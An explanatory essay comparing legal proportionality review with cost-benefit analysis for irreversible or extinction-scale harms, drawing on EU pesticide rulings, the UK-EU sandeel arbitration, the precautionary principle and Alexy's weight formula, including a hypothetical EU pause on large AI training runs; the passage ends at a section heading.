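# Legal proportionality and cost-benefit analysis when harms are irreversible

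## The question and the two methods

Legal proportionality and cost-benefit analysis are two methods for judging whether a safety measure costs too much. Both apply to a common situation in regulation, in which a public authority can restrict an activity that may be dangerous, such as the sale of a pesticide or the use of a fuel additive. The restriction has a fairly certain cost that somebody will have to bear soon. The harm it would prevent may never happen, but if it does, it may be permanent. The authority has to choose between restricting the activity and letting it continue before it knows whether the harm will happen.

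Irreversibility matters because regulation usually relies on correcting mistakes. If a limit on a chemical is too lax, the legislature can tighten it, the courts can award damages, and officials can regulate the next chemical better. Much of this fails when nobody can repair the damage, and none of it works if the damage ends humanity.

Proportionality is the legal principle that the means a government chooses should fit the end it pursues. *Proportionality Review in Administrative Law* (Mathews 2017) traces its use by courts to nineteenth-century Prussia. In 1886 the Prussian Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the police could not make a landowner remove a post at the edge of his property for public safety, because lighting the post after dark would protect passers-by well enough. Courts today usually work through a fixed series of questions. The last, proportionality in the strict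 sense, is whether the burden of the measure is excessive compared with the good it does. Judges answer it through verbal reasoning rather than calculation, and they often practise deference, leaving a judgement to the regulator unless it is plainly wrong. In the European Union the principle applies to the Union's own measures and to national measures alleged to infringe the freedoms in its treaties.

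In cost-benefit analysis, an analyst expresses the expected gains and losses of a measure in money and compares the totals. The analyst values lives using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Future gains are reduced by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*, a review of a book that attacks the method, illustrates its appeal with arsenic in drinking water. A regulator could set the limit at twenty, ten, five or three parts per billion, and each step down usually costs more and protects more. Suppose the strictest limit costs $900 million a year, and going from ten parts to three prevents at most five deaths a year. Comparing costs and benefits at each level might help the regulator decide where to stop, which a general resolve to be careful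 does not.

### Reviewing a decision and making one

The arsenic example has four options, while the Prussian case has one police order that had already been issued. This difference is typical, because proportionality is mainly a standard courts use to review other people's decisions, and cost-benefit analysis is mainly a tool for making decisions.

Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2021), in *Protecting Rights in the Policy Process*, compare constitutional review with policy analysis in general, but most of what they say about policy analysis also holds for cost-benefit analysis. An analyst works before the decision and looks for the best of several alternatives that can still change. A court works after the decision, only if somebody brings a case, and reviews only the measure that the government adopted. It asks whether that measure meets a minimum standard, not whether it was the best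 available. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan compare the analyst's job to getting the highest average mark over a set of tasks, and the court's requirement to a pass in one particular task.

The two methods can therefore give different answers about the same measure without contradicting each other. If a pesticide ban costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, an economist would advise against it, but a court might well uphold it because costs can exceed benefits without being an excessive burden. Conversely, a court may strike down a ban whose benefits far exceed its costs if a milder rule would have protected people equally well. "Not disproportionate" is a weaker verdict than "worth doing", so a court's approval of a costly measure does not prove that the measure was a good idea.

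Some disputes involve both methods. *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010) concerned an EU limit on MMT, a manganese compound that refiners add to fuel. The English High Court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the limit was valid. The issues, which all related to the same article of a directive, included the impact assessment (the study of expected effects that accompanies a proposed law), the precautionary principle and proportionality.

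The division of labour between courts and analysts is not fixed. Kremnitzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan want analysts to score each alternative for its effect on rights while the policy is still undecided, partly because so few infringements reach a court. Courts can also do something close to an analyst's work, though without prices. Since the 1970s, France's highest administrative court has reviewed urban planning decisions by a method called the balance sheet, in which, as Mathews describes it, the judges compare a plan's advantages with its disadvantages.

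The court's position matters where harm may be permanent, because proportionality review starts from a burden. A company that a ban puts out of business has an obvious case to bring, while people who might suffer because the government did nothing have a harder one, though not a hopeless one. *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, reports a 2009 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had a duty to take adequate precautions against exposure to cyanide, even though the applicants could not prove that cyanide had caused the asthma at issue. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this asymmetry, at least on paper, because it includes doing nothing among the options it compares.

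### Irreversible, catastrophic and extinction-scale harm

Writers on regulation often run "irreversible" and "catastrophic" together, but they describe different properties.

Irreversible harm cannot be undone, or can be undone only at a cost far above that of preventing it. Catastrophic harm kills very many people or cripples a whole society. The extinction of an obscure beetle species is irreversible but not catastrophic for humanity. A large earthquake under a city is a catastrophe, yet the survivors can rebuild, and the city may be richer a few decades later than it was before.

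The deaths in the earthquake example are irreversible. When people call a disaster reversible, they mean that something larger, such as a city, an economy or an ecosystem, can recover. It therefore helps to ask exactly what a claim about irreversibility refers to. Leaded petrol shows that one case can have both reversible and irreversible parts. Governments were able to ban the fuel, but scientists have since linked high childhood exposure to brain damage, and a ban does nothing for the children who had already breathed the fumes.

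Extinction-scale harm is harm that would end humanity. Besides being irreversible and catastrophic, it would leave nobody to repair the damage, receive compensation or learn from what happened. After an earthquake, by contrast, there are still engineers, courts and taxpayers, and after a species of beetle disappears, biologists can still work out why and protect the next one. Human extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations.

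### Risk and deep uncertainty

The severity of a harm is separate from how much anyone knows about its likelihood. A regulator faces a risk, in the narrow sense, when it knows what could happen and has well-founded probabilities for it. Road deaths are an example. The same roads and much the same drivers produce a similar number of deaths each year, and a regulator can estimate the effect of a lower speed limit from places that have tried one. Deep uncertainty means that nobody can give well-founded probabilities to the outcomes.

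Bourguignon's glossary distinguishes further between "uncertainty", where harmful effects are likely but their probabilities are unknown, and "ignorance", where even the effects are unknown. Knowledge about halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, went through these stages. Their use as refrigerants became widespread in the 1930s, when a regulator could not have listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible effect. In 1974 scientists suggested that the chemicals could destroy ozone. Some countries began to restrict or ban them in 1977, based on a plausible mechanism rather than a measured frequency. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 provided for phasing out the substances responsible.

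Deep uncertainty is a particular problem for cost-benefit analysis, because an expected loss is a probability multiplied by a loss, and the probability is unknown. An analyst can always assume a probability, but it is hard to defend against one a thousand times smaller. A court does not have to calculate an expected loss, but its judges must still decide how much evidence of danger justifies a heavy burden.

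### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle addresses this lack of knowledge. Under it, a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify leaving a serious risk unregulated. The principle grew out of German legislation on air pollution in the 1970s and entered the EU's treaties in 1992. There is little agreement on what it requires beyond this core idea. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017), a study of EU legislation and court rulings, cites a count of nineteen versions and sorts them roughly into weak, moderate and strong.

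The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not treat the lack of full scientific certainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This rules out only one argument for delay, so a government may still object that a measure is too expensive or would not work.

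The "or" in Principle 15 means that serious damage qualifies even if people could repair it, and irreversible damage qualifies even if it is not serious in any other way. (Garnett and Parsons print "and" instead, which would make the principle much narrower.) The principle also uses the term "cost-effective", which economists normally apply to the cheapest way of reaching a goal already set. In Bourguignon's description of cost-effectiveness analysis, policymakers fix an acceptable level of risk, and analysts then look for the least costly way to meet it. On that reading, Principle 15 rules out wasteful precautions but does not require the benefits of a precaution to exceed its costs. However, the declaration does not define the term, so a government that wants a full cost-benefit test can claim that the principle contains one.

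The usual example of a strong version is the statement in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The network convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at a US conference centre. Their statement covers any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", with no requirement that the harm be serious. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and it moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes the activity. It does not mention cost. The omission was almost certainly deliberate, since the participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt.

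In Garnett and Parsons's scheme, bans are very rare under weak precaution but likely under strong precaution, which requires an activity to wait until its proponent has shown that it is safe enough. Critics object that strong precaution undermines itself when caution is also dangerous. The New Republic gives the example of drug approval, where careful screening prevents some deaths but causes others by delaying good medicines.

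The European Commission took a middle position in guidelines it published in 2000. A precautionary measure should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, be based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and remain open to revision as new data arrive. The guidelines thus draw on both methods. Rose-Ackerman (2013), in *Precaution, Proportionality, and Cost/Benefit Analysis*, quotes the passage meant to combine them. Under it, officials assessing a measure should carry out a monetary cost-benefit analysis if one is "appropriate and possible", but they must also consider non-economic factors and give the protection of public health more weight than economic interests. The passage does not specify how much more. Weak and moderate precaution allow a regulator to act on incomplete evidence, but another method is needed to determine how far the regulator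 should go.

Europe and the United States both use precaution and cost-benefit analysis, although a familiar account assigns the first to Europe and the second to the United States. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, report a comparison of 100 risks between 1970 and 2004 that found the two roughly equal in precaution. Europe was more precautionary about genetically modified food, and the United States was more precautionary about fine-particle pollution and mad cow disease. The EU has also had its own system of regulatory impact assessment since 2001.

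### A running example

The following case is hypothetical, and its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The EU is considering a twelve-month halt on the largest AI training runs, the long computations that produce developers' most capable models. Supporters believe that such models could end humanity and that a year would give researchers time to make them safer. Opponents think the danger is speculative and that the halt would harm the economy.

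The halt costs 100 billion euros. The EU has 450 million people. The value of a statistical life is 4 million euros.

The example deliberately omits how much the halt would lower the probability of extinction. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to estimate this figure, and experts' estimates differ widely. An economist advising the EU needs the figure, or some substitute, to finish the calculation. If the EU adopted the halt and a developer challenged it in court, the judges could reach a verdict without the figure, but they would have to decide whether a burden of 100 billion euros is excessive when the aim is everyone's survival and the evidence of danger is disputed.

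## Proportionality in the strict sense and how far courts defer

A court that reviews a safety measure for proportionality usually works through four steps. It first checks that the measure has an aim the authority may legitimately pursue. Protecting health or the environment nearly always qualifies. It then checks suitability, meaning that the measure can contribute to the aim, even if it does not fully achieve it. The third step is necessity, which requires that no less burdensome measure would serve the aim equally well. Only a measure that passes these three steps reaches proportionality in the strict sense, where the court weighs the measure's burden against its benefits.

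The Prussian order to remove the landowner's post had a legitimate aim and would have worked, but it failed the necessity test because a lamp would have been enough.

A different case shows what the last step adds. Suppose a house juts out into a narrow lane, and a few times a year somebody walks into its corner and bruises a shoulder. The owner has tried lamps, white paint and warning signs, but people still walk into it. The police order him to pull the house down. The aim is legitimate, demolition would work, and nothing milder works as well, so the order is necessary. It still fails the last step, because losing a home is a far greater harm than the few bruises it would prevent.

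The example also shows that the result of the necessity test depends heavily on how an authority defines its aim. The test compares a measure only with alternatives that protect people equally well. If white paint prevents nine accidents in ten and demolition prevents all ten, paint is not an equal alternative for an authority that aims to prevent every accident. An authority with that aim can therefore justify almost any ban as necessary, and only the last step, proportionality in the strict sense, can rule the ban out.

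The legal theorist Robert Alexy has tried to express the weighing in this last step as a formula. Critics object that the values at stake often cannot be measured on a common scale.

### The "manifestly inappropriate" standard

The Court of Justice set out the EU version of the test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on certain growth hormones in livestock farming. A prohibition must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective, the legislature must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims. But the Court said that in agricultural policy, where the treaties give the EU's institutions political responsibility, it would strike down only measures that were "manifestly inappropriate" to their objective. It upheld the hormone ban and has since applied the same standard to other fields in which the legislature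 makes broad political, economic and social choices.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the resulting form of review, in which judges check only whether an institution with broad discretion made a manifest error, misused its power or manifestly exceeded the limits of its discretion. In the case of the post, a deferential court would intervene only if the police had been plainly wrong to think a lamp was not good enough, whereas a court without this restraint would decide that question for itself.

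The Court of Justice tends to be stricter with national measures that restrict trade between member states, and the dispute in those cases is usually about necessity. A government that bans a product may have to explain why a warning label would not be enough.

How often the last step decides a case varies between courts. In a 2007 article comparing German and Canadian constitutional cases, Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, found that the last step was highly relevant in Germany but played only a residual role in Canada. In EU law, the last step seldom decides a case alone. The Court of Justice often merges it with the necessity test, and under the "manifestly inappropriate" standard a challenger must show a gross imbalance. The judges in the rulings discussed below never found that a measure served its aim and had no milder alternative but was still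 too burdensome.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission wrote its 2000 guidelines for officials designing a precautionary measure, before any court is involved. Under section 6.3.1, on proportionality, measures must fit the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk, which rarely exists. An authority that follows this rule cannot justify a ban simply by demanding absolute safety.

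Officials should also consider less restrictive options that protect people equally well, such as tighter controls, lower exposure, provisional limits, advice to vulnerable groups or a safer substitute. The Commission did not rule out total bans, which may be disproportionate to some potential risks but the only possible response to others.

Under section 6.3.1, officials compare a measure with the level of protection that the authority wants, and the European Commission regarded the choice of an acceptable level of risk as "eminently political". This makes the section closer to a necessity test than to proportionality in the strict sense. Officials can use it to find out whether a measure goes further than the chosen level requires, but not to decide whether that level is worth its cost.

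Under the part of section 6.3.1 most useful for irreversible harm, officials must count long-term effects when they judge whether rapid action is proportionate, including effects that will appear only ten or twenty years later or will affect future generations. The Commission reasons that nobody can reduce such a risk after exposure, as leaded petrol shows. It did not set a discount rate for these later effects or say how much weight they should carry against present costs.

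Section 6.3.4 covers the weighing itself and makes cost-benefit analysis only one part of the examination. Officials must compare acting with not acting over the short and long term, and the measure must bring an overall advantage in reducing the risk to an acceptable level. They may also have to consider how well each option works and whether the public accepts it. The Commission added that a society may be willing to pay more to protect something it prioritizes, such as health or the environment.

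Under section 6.3.4, the comparison should cover the "most likely" positive and negative consequences, which is a problem when the harm is a rare disaster. If a chemical has a one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying a fishery, the most likely consequence of doing nothing is that the fishery survives. Read literally, the section would let officials ignore the danger that made them consider a ban, whereas an expected-loss calculation would include it. The Commission probably did not intend this, since elsewhere in the guidelines it told officials to take account of a minority scientific view if the minority was credible and reputable.

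### Pfizer and the pesticide rulings

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) linked cost-benefit analysis directly to proportionality. Pfizer produced virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council, made up of national ministers, withdrew the drug's authorisation because it feared that resistant bacteria in animals would pass their resistance to bacteria in people and make related medicines less effective. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate danger to public health.

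The Court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a purely hypothetical risk, but that the Council did not have to wait for proof of harm. In paragraph 410 it treated cost-benefit analysis as a particular expression of the principle of proportionality in cases about managing risk.

Paragraph 410 implies that an authority must compare advantages with disadvantages in some form as part of the proportionality test. The rest of the judgment suggests that this need not be an economist's calculation. The judges did not require the Council to show that the ban's benefits exceeded its costs in money, and they accepted that protecting human health can justify even substantial losses for particular businesses.

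The General Court of the European Union enforced such a duty on 17 May 2018, when it decided two challenges to EU restrictions on insecticides that can harm bees (press release, *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions*, 2018). In one, the chemical company BASF challenged limits on fipronil, which the Commission had confined to greenhouse crops and the seeds of a few vegetables, including leeks, onions and cabbages. The Court annulled these limits because the Commission had not first assessed the consequences of acting against those of not acting.

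The legal ground was a breach of the precautionary principle, which in this case helped a manufacturer against a regulator. The duty to compare action with inaction is set out in section 6.3.4 of the guidelines. BASF won only in part. A separate ban on selling and using seeds treated with fipronil remained in force, and BASF had no right to challenge it because it did not sell such seeds.

Bayer and Syngenta lost their challenge to the Commission's restrictions on three neonicotinoids, which are insecticides chemically related to nicotine. The restrictions banned most uses of them on about 100 crops, including maize, sunflowers and rapeseed. Syngenta had also sought at least €367.9 million in compensation.

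The evidence was far from complete. According to the General Court of the European Union in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the European Food Safety Authority first examined three studies of how low doses affect bees. It noted that the experiments used higher concentrations than are normally found in nectar and called for more research. In January 2013 it reported that several uses of the pesticides posed high acute risks to bees, through dust from treated seeds and residues in pollen and nectar, but it also reported many gaps in the data. The Commission imposed its restrictions that May.

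The restrictions stood largely because the legislature had already decided how much protection bees should have. Under a regulation in force since June 2011, the EU may approve a pesticide only if honeybees' exposure to it is negligible or it has no unacceptable effects on the survival and development of colonies. The Commission therefore had to show that the three substances no longer met this requirement. The EU's General Court held that it had done so, and found no manifest error and no misapplication of the principle of proportionality.

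They also accepted the ban on treated seeds as the only way to give the restrictions practical effect. Without it, seeds already treated could have been sold and sown in countries that had not yet acted. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in May 2021 (C-499/18 P).

BASF won because the Commission had never examined how its limits on fipronil would affect the interests at stake, or what would happen to those interests without the limits. These rulings do not establish that fipronil was safer than the neonicotinoids, or that the limits were too expensive.

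### The sandeel closures

An arbitration between the EU and the United Kingdom shows the weighing in more detail, because the arbitrators examined two decisions about the same activity. Sandeels are small fish that seabirds, seals and larger fish eat, and Danish factories turn them into fishmeal and oil. In March 2024 the UK closed its part of the North Sea to sandeel fishing, with separate decisions for English and Scottish waters. EU vessels held about 97 percent of the North Sea sandeel quota, so they bore almost all the cost.

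The EU challenged both closures under the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the treaty that has governed its relations with the UK since Brexit. A three-member tribunal decided the case on 28 April 2025 in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Ruling* (2025).

The duty in the agreement is weaker than the one in EU law. A party that adopts a fisheries measure must "have regard to" the principle of applying proportionate measures. The tribunal held that ministers must engage seriously with the principle but may depart from it for good reasons. It also declined to make necessity a separate requirement. In its view, considering milder alternatives was a useful way to test a measure, but ministers did not have to do it.

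The arbitrators distinguished this weighing from cost-benefit analysis. A measure can be proportionate even if its benefits do not outweigh its costs. Some effects cannot be measured on a common scale, and the weight each deserves may depend on value judgements. Even when all the effects can be measured on one scale, the benefits need not be larger. However, the more the harm exceeds the benefit, the more doubtful the measure's proportionality becomes.

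The UK and the EU disagreed about how closely the Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal should review the UK ministers' decision. The UK argued that it was enough for the ministers to have "properly grappled" with the question. The EU wanted the tribunal to examine whether they had weighed the effects properly. The tribunal took a position in between. It would check that the ministers had considered the relevant factors and had actually used them in the weighing, but it would not remake the decision or ask whether they had struck the right balance.

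The main differences between the two decisions were as follows.

| | English waters | Scottish waters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to EU vessels, in lost revenue | £41.2 million a year | £3.1 to £4.0 million a year |
| Benefit to wildlife | No price; a predicted 7% rise in seabird biomass in about ten years | No price; a verbal assessment of gains for sandeels, seabirds, whitefish and marine mammals |
| EU vessels' access rights until June 2026 | No sign that ministers considered them | Ministers considered them |
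| Reason for acting before that date | No analysis | Heavy seabird deaths from avian flu in 2022 |
| Result | Failed | Passed |

In both decisions, officials priced the lost catch but not the benefit to wildlife. The tribunal did not object. It accepted that monetary costs are hard to compare with unpriced environmental benefits, and that near-term costs are hard to compare with later benefits.

The tribunal also tolerated errors. The English figure of 7 percent came from a computer model of the North Sea food web, and the arbitrators thought the model probably overstated the benefit of a closure because of how it calculated the number of sandeels killed by fishing. Ministers may also have underestimated the cost by assuming that EU vessels could catch other fish or move to EU waters. Neither problem was enough to defeat the closure. In the tribunal's view, an error of estimation matters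 if it is serious enough that it may alter the balance.

The English closure failed because officials had not considered the right of access to waters under the agreement. Each side grants the other's vessels full access during an adjustment period that runs until 30 June 2026. The tribunal distinguished this right from the money that fishers would lose. Ministers also had to take into account that both parties benefit when the agreement works predictably.

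The English decision papers contained one sentence saying that the closure would not breach any access obligations. They did not mention the adjustment period or explain why the closure was too urgent to wait until that period ended. The arbitrators concluded that the omission had compromised the weighing as a whole.

The Scottish papers dealt with all of this. They referred to the access rights, cited the bird deaths as a reason for urgency, and compared a full closure with partial, seasonal and voluntary closures. Officials concluded that the monetary costs did not outweigh the potential non-monetary gains. The tribunal accepted that the costs and gains had been weighed and did not ask whether the conclusion was correct.

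The Scottish closure also cost at most a tenth as much as the English one, which may have made it easier to defend. But the tribunal did not rely on this difference, and it did not hold that £41.2 million a year was too much to pay for 7 percent more seabirds.

Before the reasoning became final, the UK Government objected in *The United Kingdom's Request to Review Precise Aspects* (2025) that the agreement protects the social and economic benefits of stability, not stability as an interest in its own right. Officials had already counted those benefits, because they calculated the £41.2 million by assuming that EU vessels would otherwise have kept fishing as before. An economist might make the same point by warning against double counting. If a right to fish is worth only the fish caught under it, the value of the catch already includes the value of the right.

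The tribunal's answer depends on the right being worth more than that, a view that has some merit. A state that expects its partner to keep an agreement can plan on that basis, and one broken promise may damage its confidence in others. The UK also complained that it had not expected the point to decide the case and might otherwise have submitted more evidence. The arbitrators replied that a request for review was not an appeal and left their conclusion unchanged.

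### What the UK did next

In its *Response to arbitration tribunal final report*, the UK Government called the fault a "procedural error" and said it had no legal obligation to reverse the closure. Its officials then repeated the weighing with the missing interest included.

The *De-Minimis Assessment update* (2025) from Defra, the environment department, used more recent catches for its new estimate that EU vessels would lose about £30 million a year. The estimate assumed that the vessels would replace none of the lost fish, and it counted revenue rather than profit, so the real loss was probably smaller. The Danish government's estimate had been £13 million. Defra still did not price the benefits, because healthy ecosystems have no market and reliable data are missing for many of the things they provide. For illustration, it cited a value of £211 billion for the parts of the UK's marine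 environment that statisticians can value, but this figure does not show how much a single closure adds.

In advice dated 13 May, the UK Government (2025) weighed the EU's access rights against the reasons for acting immediately. Seabirds were still declining, the country was in its largest recorded outbreak of avian flu, and climate change was likely to make sandeels scarcer. Officials concluded that waiting until the adjustment period ended would make the seabird populations more vulnerable. On 19 May the government decided to keep English waters closed.

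On the same day, the UK and the EU agreed on a further period of mutual access, from July 2026 to June 2038. Waiting until the EU's access rights ended would now have meant a delay of thirteen years instead of one. In further advice dated 17 June, the UK Government (2025) considered the new arrangement and kept the closure, reasoning that the case for urgency was even stronger when the alternative was to wait until after 2038.

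### Whether deference leaves the last step empty

Both successful challenges succeeded because the authority had failed to consider something. The Commission had made no prior assessment for fipronil, and the English ministers had not considered the EU's access rights. This supports the view that courts check whether the weighing took place more than they check its result. The evidence is limited, though, because there are only a few cases and the Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal in the sandeel case applied an unusually weak duty. That tribunal also insisted that it was reviewing more than procedure, because a serious error about costs or benefits, or a very large gap between them, could still count against a measure.

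Critics of deference can point to what happened after the sandeel ruling. The EU won on the English closure, but the UK improved its written justification and kept the waters closed. If an authority can reach any result it likes as long as it lists the right factors, the last step does not protect anyone from an excessive burden. A fisher could still lose his livelihood, even though ministers had considered the effect on him.

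Having to write down the reasons is still useful. The UK had to explain why the closure could not wait, and its revised figures gave opponents something specific to dispute. A duty to assess consequences may also discourage measures that nobody could defend in writing, but this effect is hard to observe because such measures would rarely reach a court.

The main defence of deference is that elected bodies should choose the level of protection. People disagree about how many fishing jobs a healthier seabird population is worth, and legal training does not settle the question. Voters can remove a government, but not a judge, for getting the balance wrong. German courts have reasoned in a similar way about the remote risk of a nuclear catastrophe. On this view, the last step is still useful for catching extreme cases such as the demolished house, and the rarity of such cases is not a defect.

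This defence fits the neonicotinoid ruling well, because the European Parliament and the Council had written the standard for bees into legislation. It fits the fipronil case less well, because the Commission, which voters do not elect directly, imposed the limits. It is weakest for the sandeel closures. In the English consultation, 98 percent of responses favoured a full closure, but the cost to UK vessels was negligible, and the Danish crews and factory workers who stood to lose most had no vote in British elections. For people in their position, a tribunal that makes ministers consider treaty rights is a partial substitute for a vote, although here it did not reopen the fishery.

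## Whether legal balancing is indeterminate

Weighing a house against a few bruises is easy. Weighing a fishery against seabirds is harder, and the tribunal in the sandeel case never ruled on whether the English closure was worth its cost. Some critics think that no court could have done so on legal grounds. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To weigh a burden against a benefit, a court needs a common scale for both.
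2. Rights and public goods have no common scale.
3. The law therefore cannot determine which side is heavier, and the result expresses the judge's own preference.

If legal balancing is indeterminate, then when a company challenges a ban at the last step of the proportionality test, the result depends only on whether the judges hearing the case like the ban.

The best-known version of the objection that balancing is indeterminate comes from the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. In a 1988 case about whether a state law burdened trade between states too heavily, he compared the Court's task to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) quotes two German versions. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that balancing has no rational standards, so judges do it arbitrarily or out of unreflective habit. The constitutional lawyer Bernhard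 Schlink thought it came down to "subjective and decisionistic evaluations", meaning that somebody simply decides. In 2009 the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis added a moral complaint. He called proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity, and wanted judges to argue openly about the moral questions in rights disputes.

### Three different complaints

Lawyers use the word "incommensurable" for at least three complaints, and an argument for one may do nothing for the others.

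In the strict sense, two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure, which is true of most things that courts weigh. Money is the only unit that covers both a fisher's livelihood and the survival of a seabird colony, and many people reject it for this purpose. But people can rank things without a unit. A broken leg plainly hurts more than a stubbed toe, although nobody has a unit for pain. The premise that balancing needs a common scale is therefore too strong if "scale" means something with units.

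Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, thinks Scalia's image is misleading for a similar reason. Nobody can rank a length against a weight, but people compare apples with oranges all the time, for instance by price. Borowski takes the fruit example from the American legal scholar T. Alexander Aleinikoff, who thought that critics overstated their case, though others often cite him as a sceptic. Aleinikoff had a more modest and probably better worry, which was that it is difficult to find a scale that does not depend on the judges' personal preferences.

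The legal philosopher Francisco Urbina makes a stronger claim in *A Critique of Proportionality*. When two options are each better in a different respect, there may be no further property that settles which is better overall. In that case the options have no overall ranking, whether or not there are units for measuring them.

A small change to the sandeel case shows why this is plausible. Suppose a minister cannot say that closing the fishery is better or worse than leaving it open. If the two options were exactly equal, cutting the cost of the closure by £1,000 a year would make it the better choice, but hardly anyone would be convinced that it does. So the closure seems to be neither better nor worse than the open fishery, nor equal to it.

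The philosopher Ruth Chang replies by starting from easy comparisons between different kinds of value. A home and an unbruised shoulder are very different goods, but the police order to demolish the house is clearly excessive. If the accidents at the corner became slightly worse, again and again, until they included broken bones and then deaths, it would be odd for one more small injury to suddenly make the comparison impossible. If it never does, the hard cases are comparable too. The weakness of this argument is that it resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, where the fact that removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else does not prove that three grains are a heap.

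The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott has developed the complaint that legal balancing is vague. His example is a British immigration rule that refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21. The government wanted to deter forced marriages, but the rule also kept apart young couples who had married freely. It would clearly have been disproportionate if it had stopped hardly any forced marriages, and clearly proportionate if it had stopped a great many and delayed few willing couples. Endicott thinks that in some cases between these extremes, a judge could know every relevant fact and still find no true answer. Courts must decide these cases anyway, and he accepts that a legal system may have good reasons to give courts that power.

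The easy cases are strong evidence against Urbina's complaint, at least if he means it to cover all balancing, but not against Endicott's, because Endicott accepts them.

### Alexy's two laws and the weight formula

Alexy argues that a court can compare things that have little in common, such as an insult and a sum of money, by how much each matters from the point of view of the constitution. In one of his examples, a regional court ordered the German satirical magazine *Titanic* to pay 12,000 marks to a paraplegic reserve officer it had called a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". People disagree about how much the insult and the payment matter constitutionally, but they are answering the same question and can give each other reasons. Alexy thinks anyone who denies that this shared point of view exists must also claim that rational argument about constitutional values is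 impossible.

This answer leaves much open. Two judges can agree that constitutional importance is the right question and still disagree about the result, because the constitution does not rank free speech against personal dignity. But a judge who has to argue about constitutional importance must defend a claim about the law, which other lawyers can challenge.

Alexy then sets out two rules:

- **The substantive law of balancing.** The more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.
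- **The epistemic law of balancing.** The heavier the interference with a right, the more certain the facts behind it must be.

Under the epistemic law, a regulator that wants to close an industry needs better evidence than one that wants a warning label.

To find out how important the competing aim is, a judge asks what would happen to it without the measure. The importance of protecting health, for example, is the harm to health if the state does nothing. The judge therefore compares the loss that the measure causes with the loss that it prevents. Alexy grades each loss as light, moderate or serious. This gives nine combinations, of which three favour the right, three favour the competing aim and three are ties. In a tie, balancing gives no result and the legislature may choose.

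The weight formula adds two further factors:

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

*i* stands for the right the measure restricts and *j* for the aim it serves. *I* is the intensity of the loss on each side. *W* is abstract weight, the importance of a principle apart from the case at hand. Life, for instance, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions. The result, Wᵢ,ⱼ, is the weight of the right in this case.

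| Intensity and abstract weight | Value | Reliability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | Reliable | 1 |
| Moderate | 2 | Plausible | 1/2 |
| Serious | 4 | Not evidently false | 1/4 |

If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, or exactly 1 (a tie), the measure stands.

Alexy's simplest example is a 1997 decision in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld compulsory health warnings on tobacco. In the judges' view, the warnings were a minor interference with producers' freedom to pursue their profession, while the health risks of smoking were great. They called the outcome "obvious". The table below applies Alexy's grades to this case and some variations, assuming that the two principles have equal abstract weight and that the burden on producers is certain.

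| Measure | Evidence that it prevents serious harm | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Reliable | 1 ÷ (4 × 1) = 1/4 | Passes |
| Warning label | Not evidently false | 1 ÷ (4 × 1/4) = 1 | Tie, so it stands |
| Total ban | Reliable | 4 ÷ (4 × 1) = 1 | Tie, so it stands |
| Total ban | Plausible | 4 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 2 | Fails |

A label survives even on weak evidence, while a ban needs strong evidence.

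The same grading can be applied to harms that cannot be counted, as in the *Titanic* case. The Constitutional Court treated the award of damages as a serious interference with free expression because it might discourage the magazine's future work. "Born murderer" was one of a series of jokes that gave people invented birth names, so the injury to the officer was moderate at most. That gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and damages for this phrase were disproportionate. "Cripple" was a serious humiliation, which gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the Court found no flaw in awarding damages for it.

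Alexy also works backwards from a ruling to the values in the formula. In 1994 the same court upheld the criminal prohibition of cannabis, although it considered the legislature's factual assumptions only plausible. Even if the harm to public health is serious, that side of the formula is at most 4 × 1/2 = 2, so the prohibition could be constitutional only if the interference with liberty was moderate or light.

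Alexy presents this as an advantage, because the formula reveals a grade that the judges never stated. But someone facing prison for possessing cannabis might well call the interference serious. The formula could show him what grade the judges must have assumed, but not whether it was right.

### Whether the numbers measure anything

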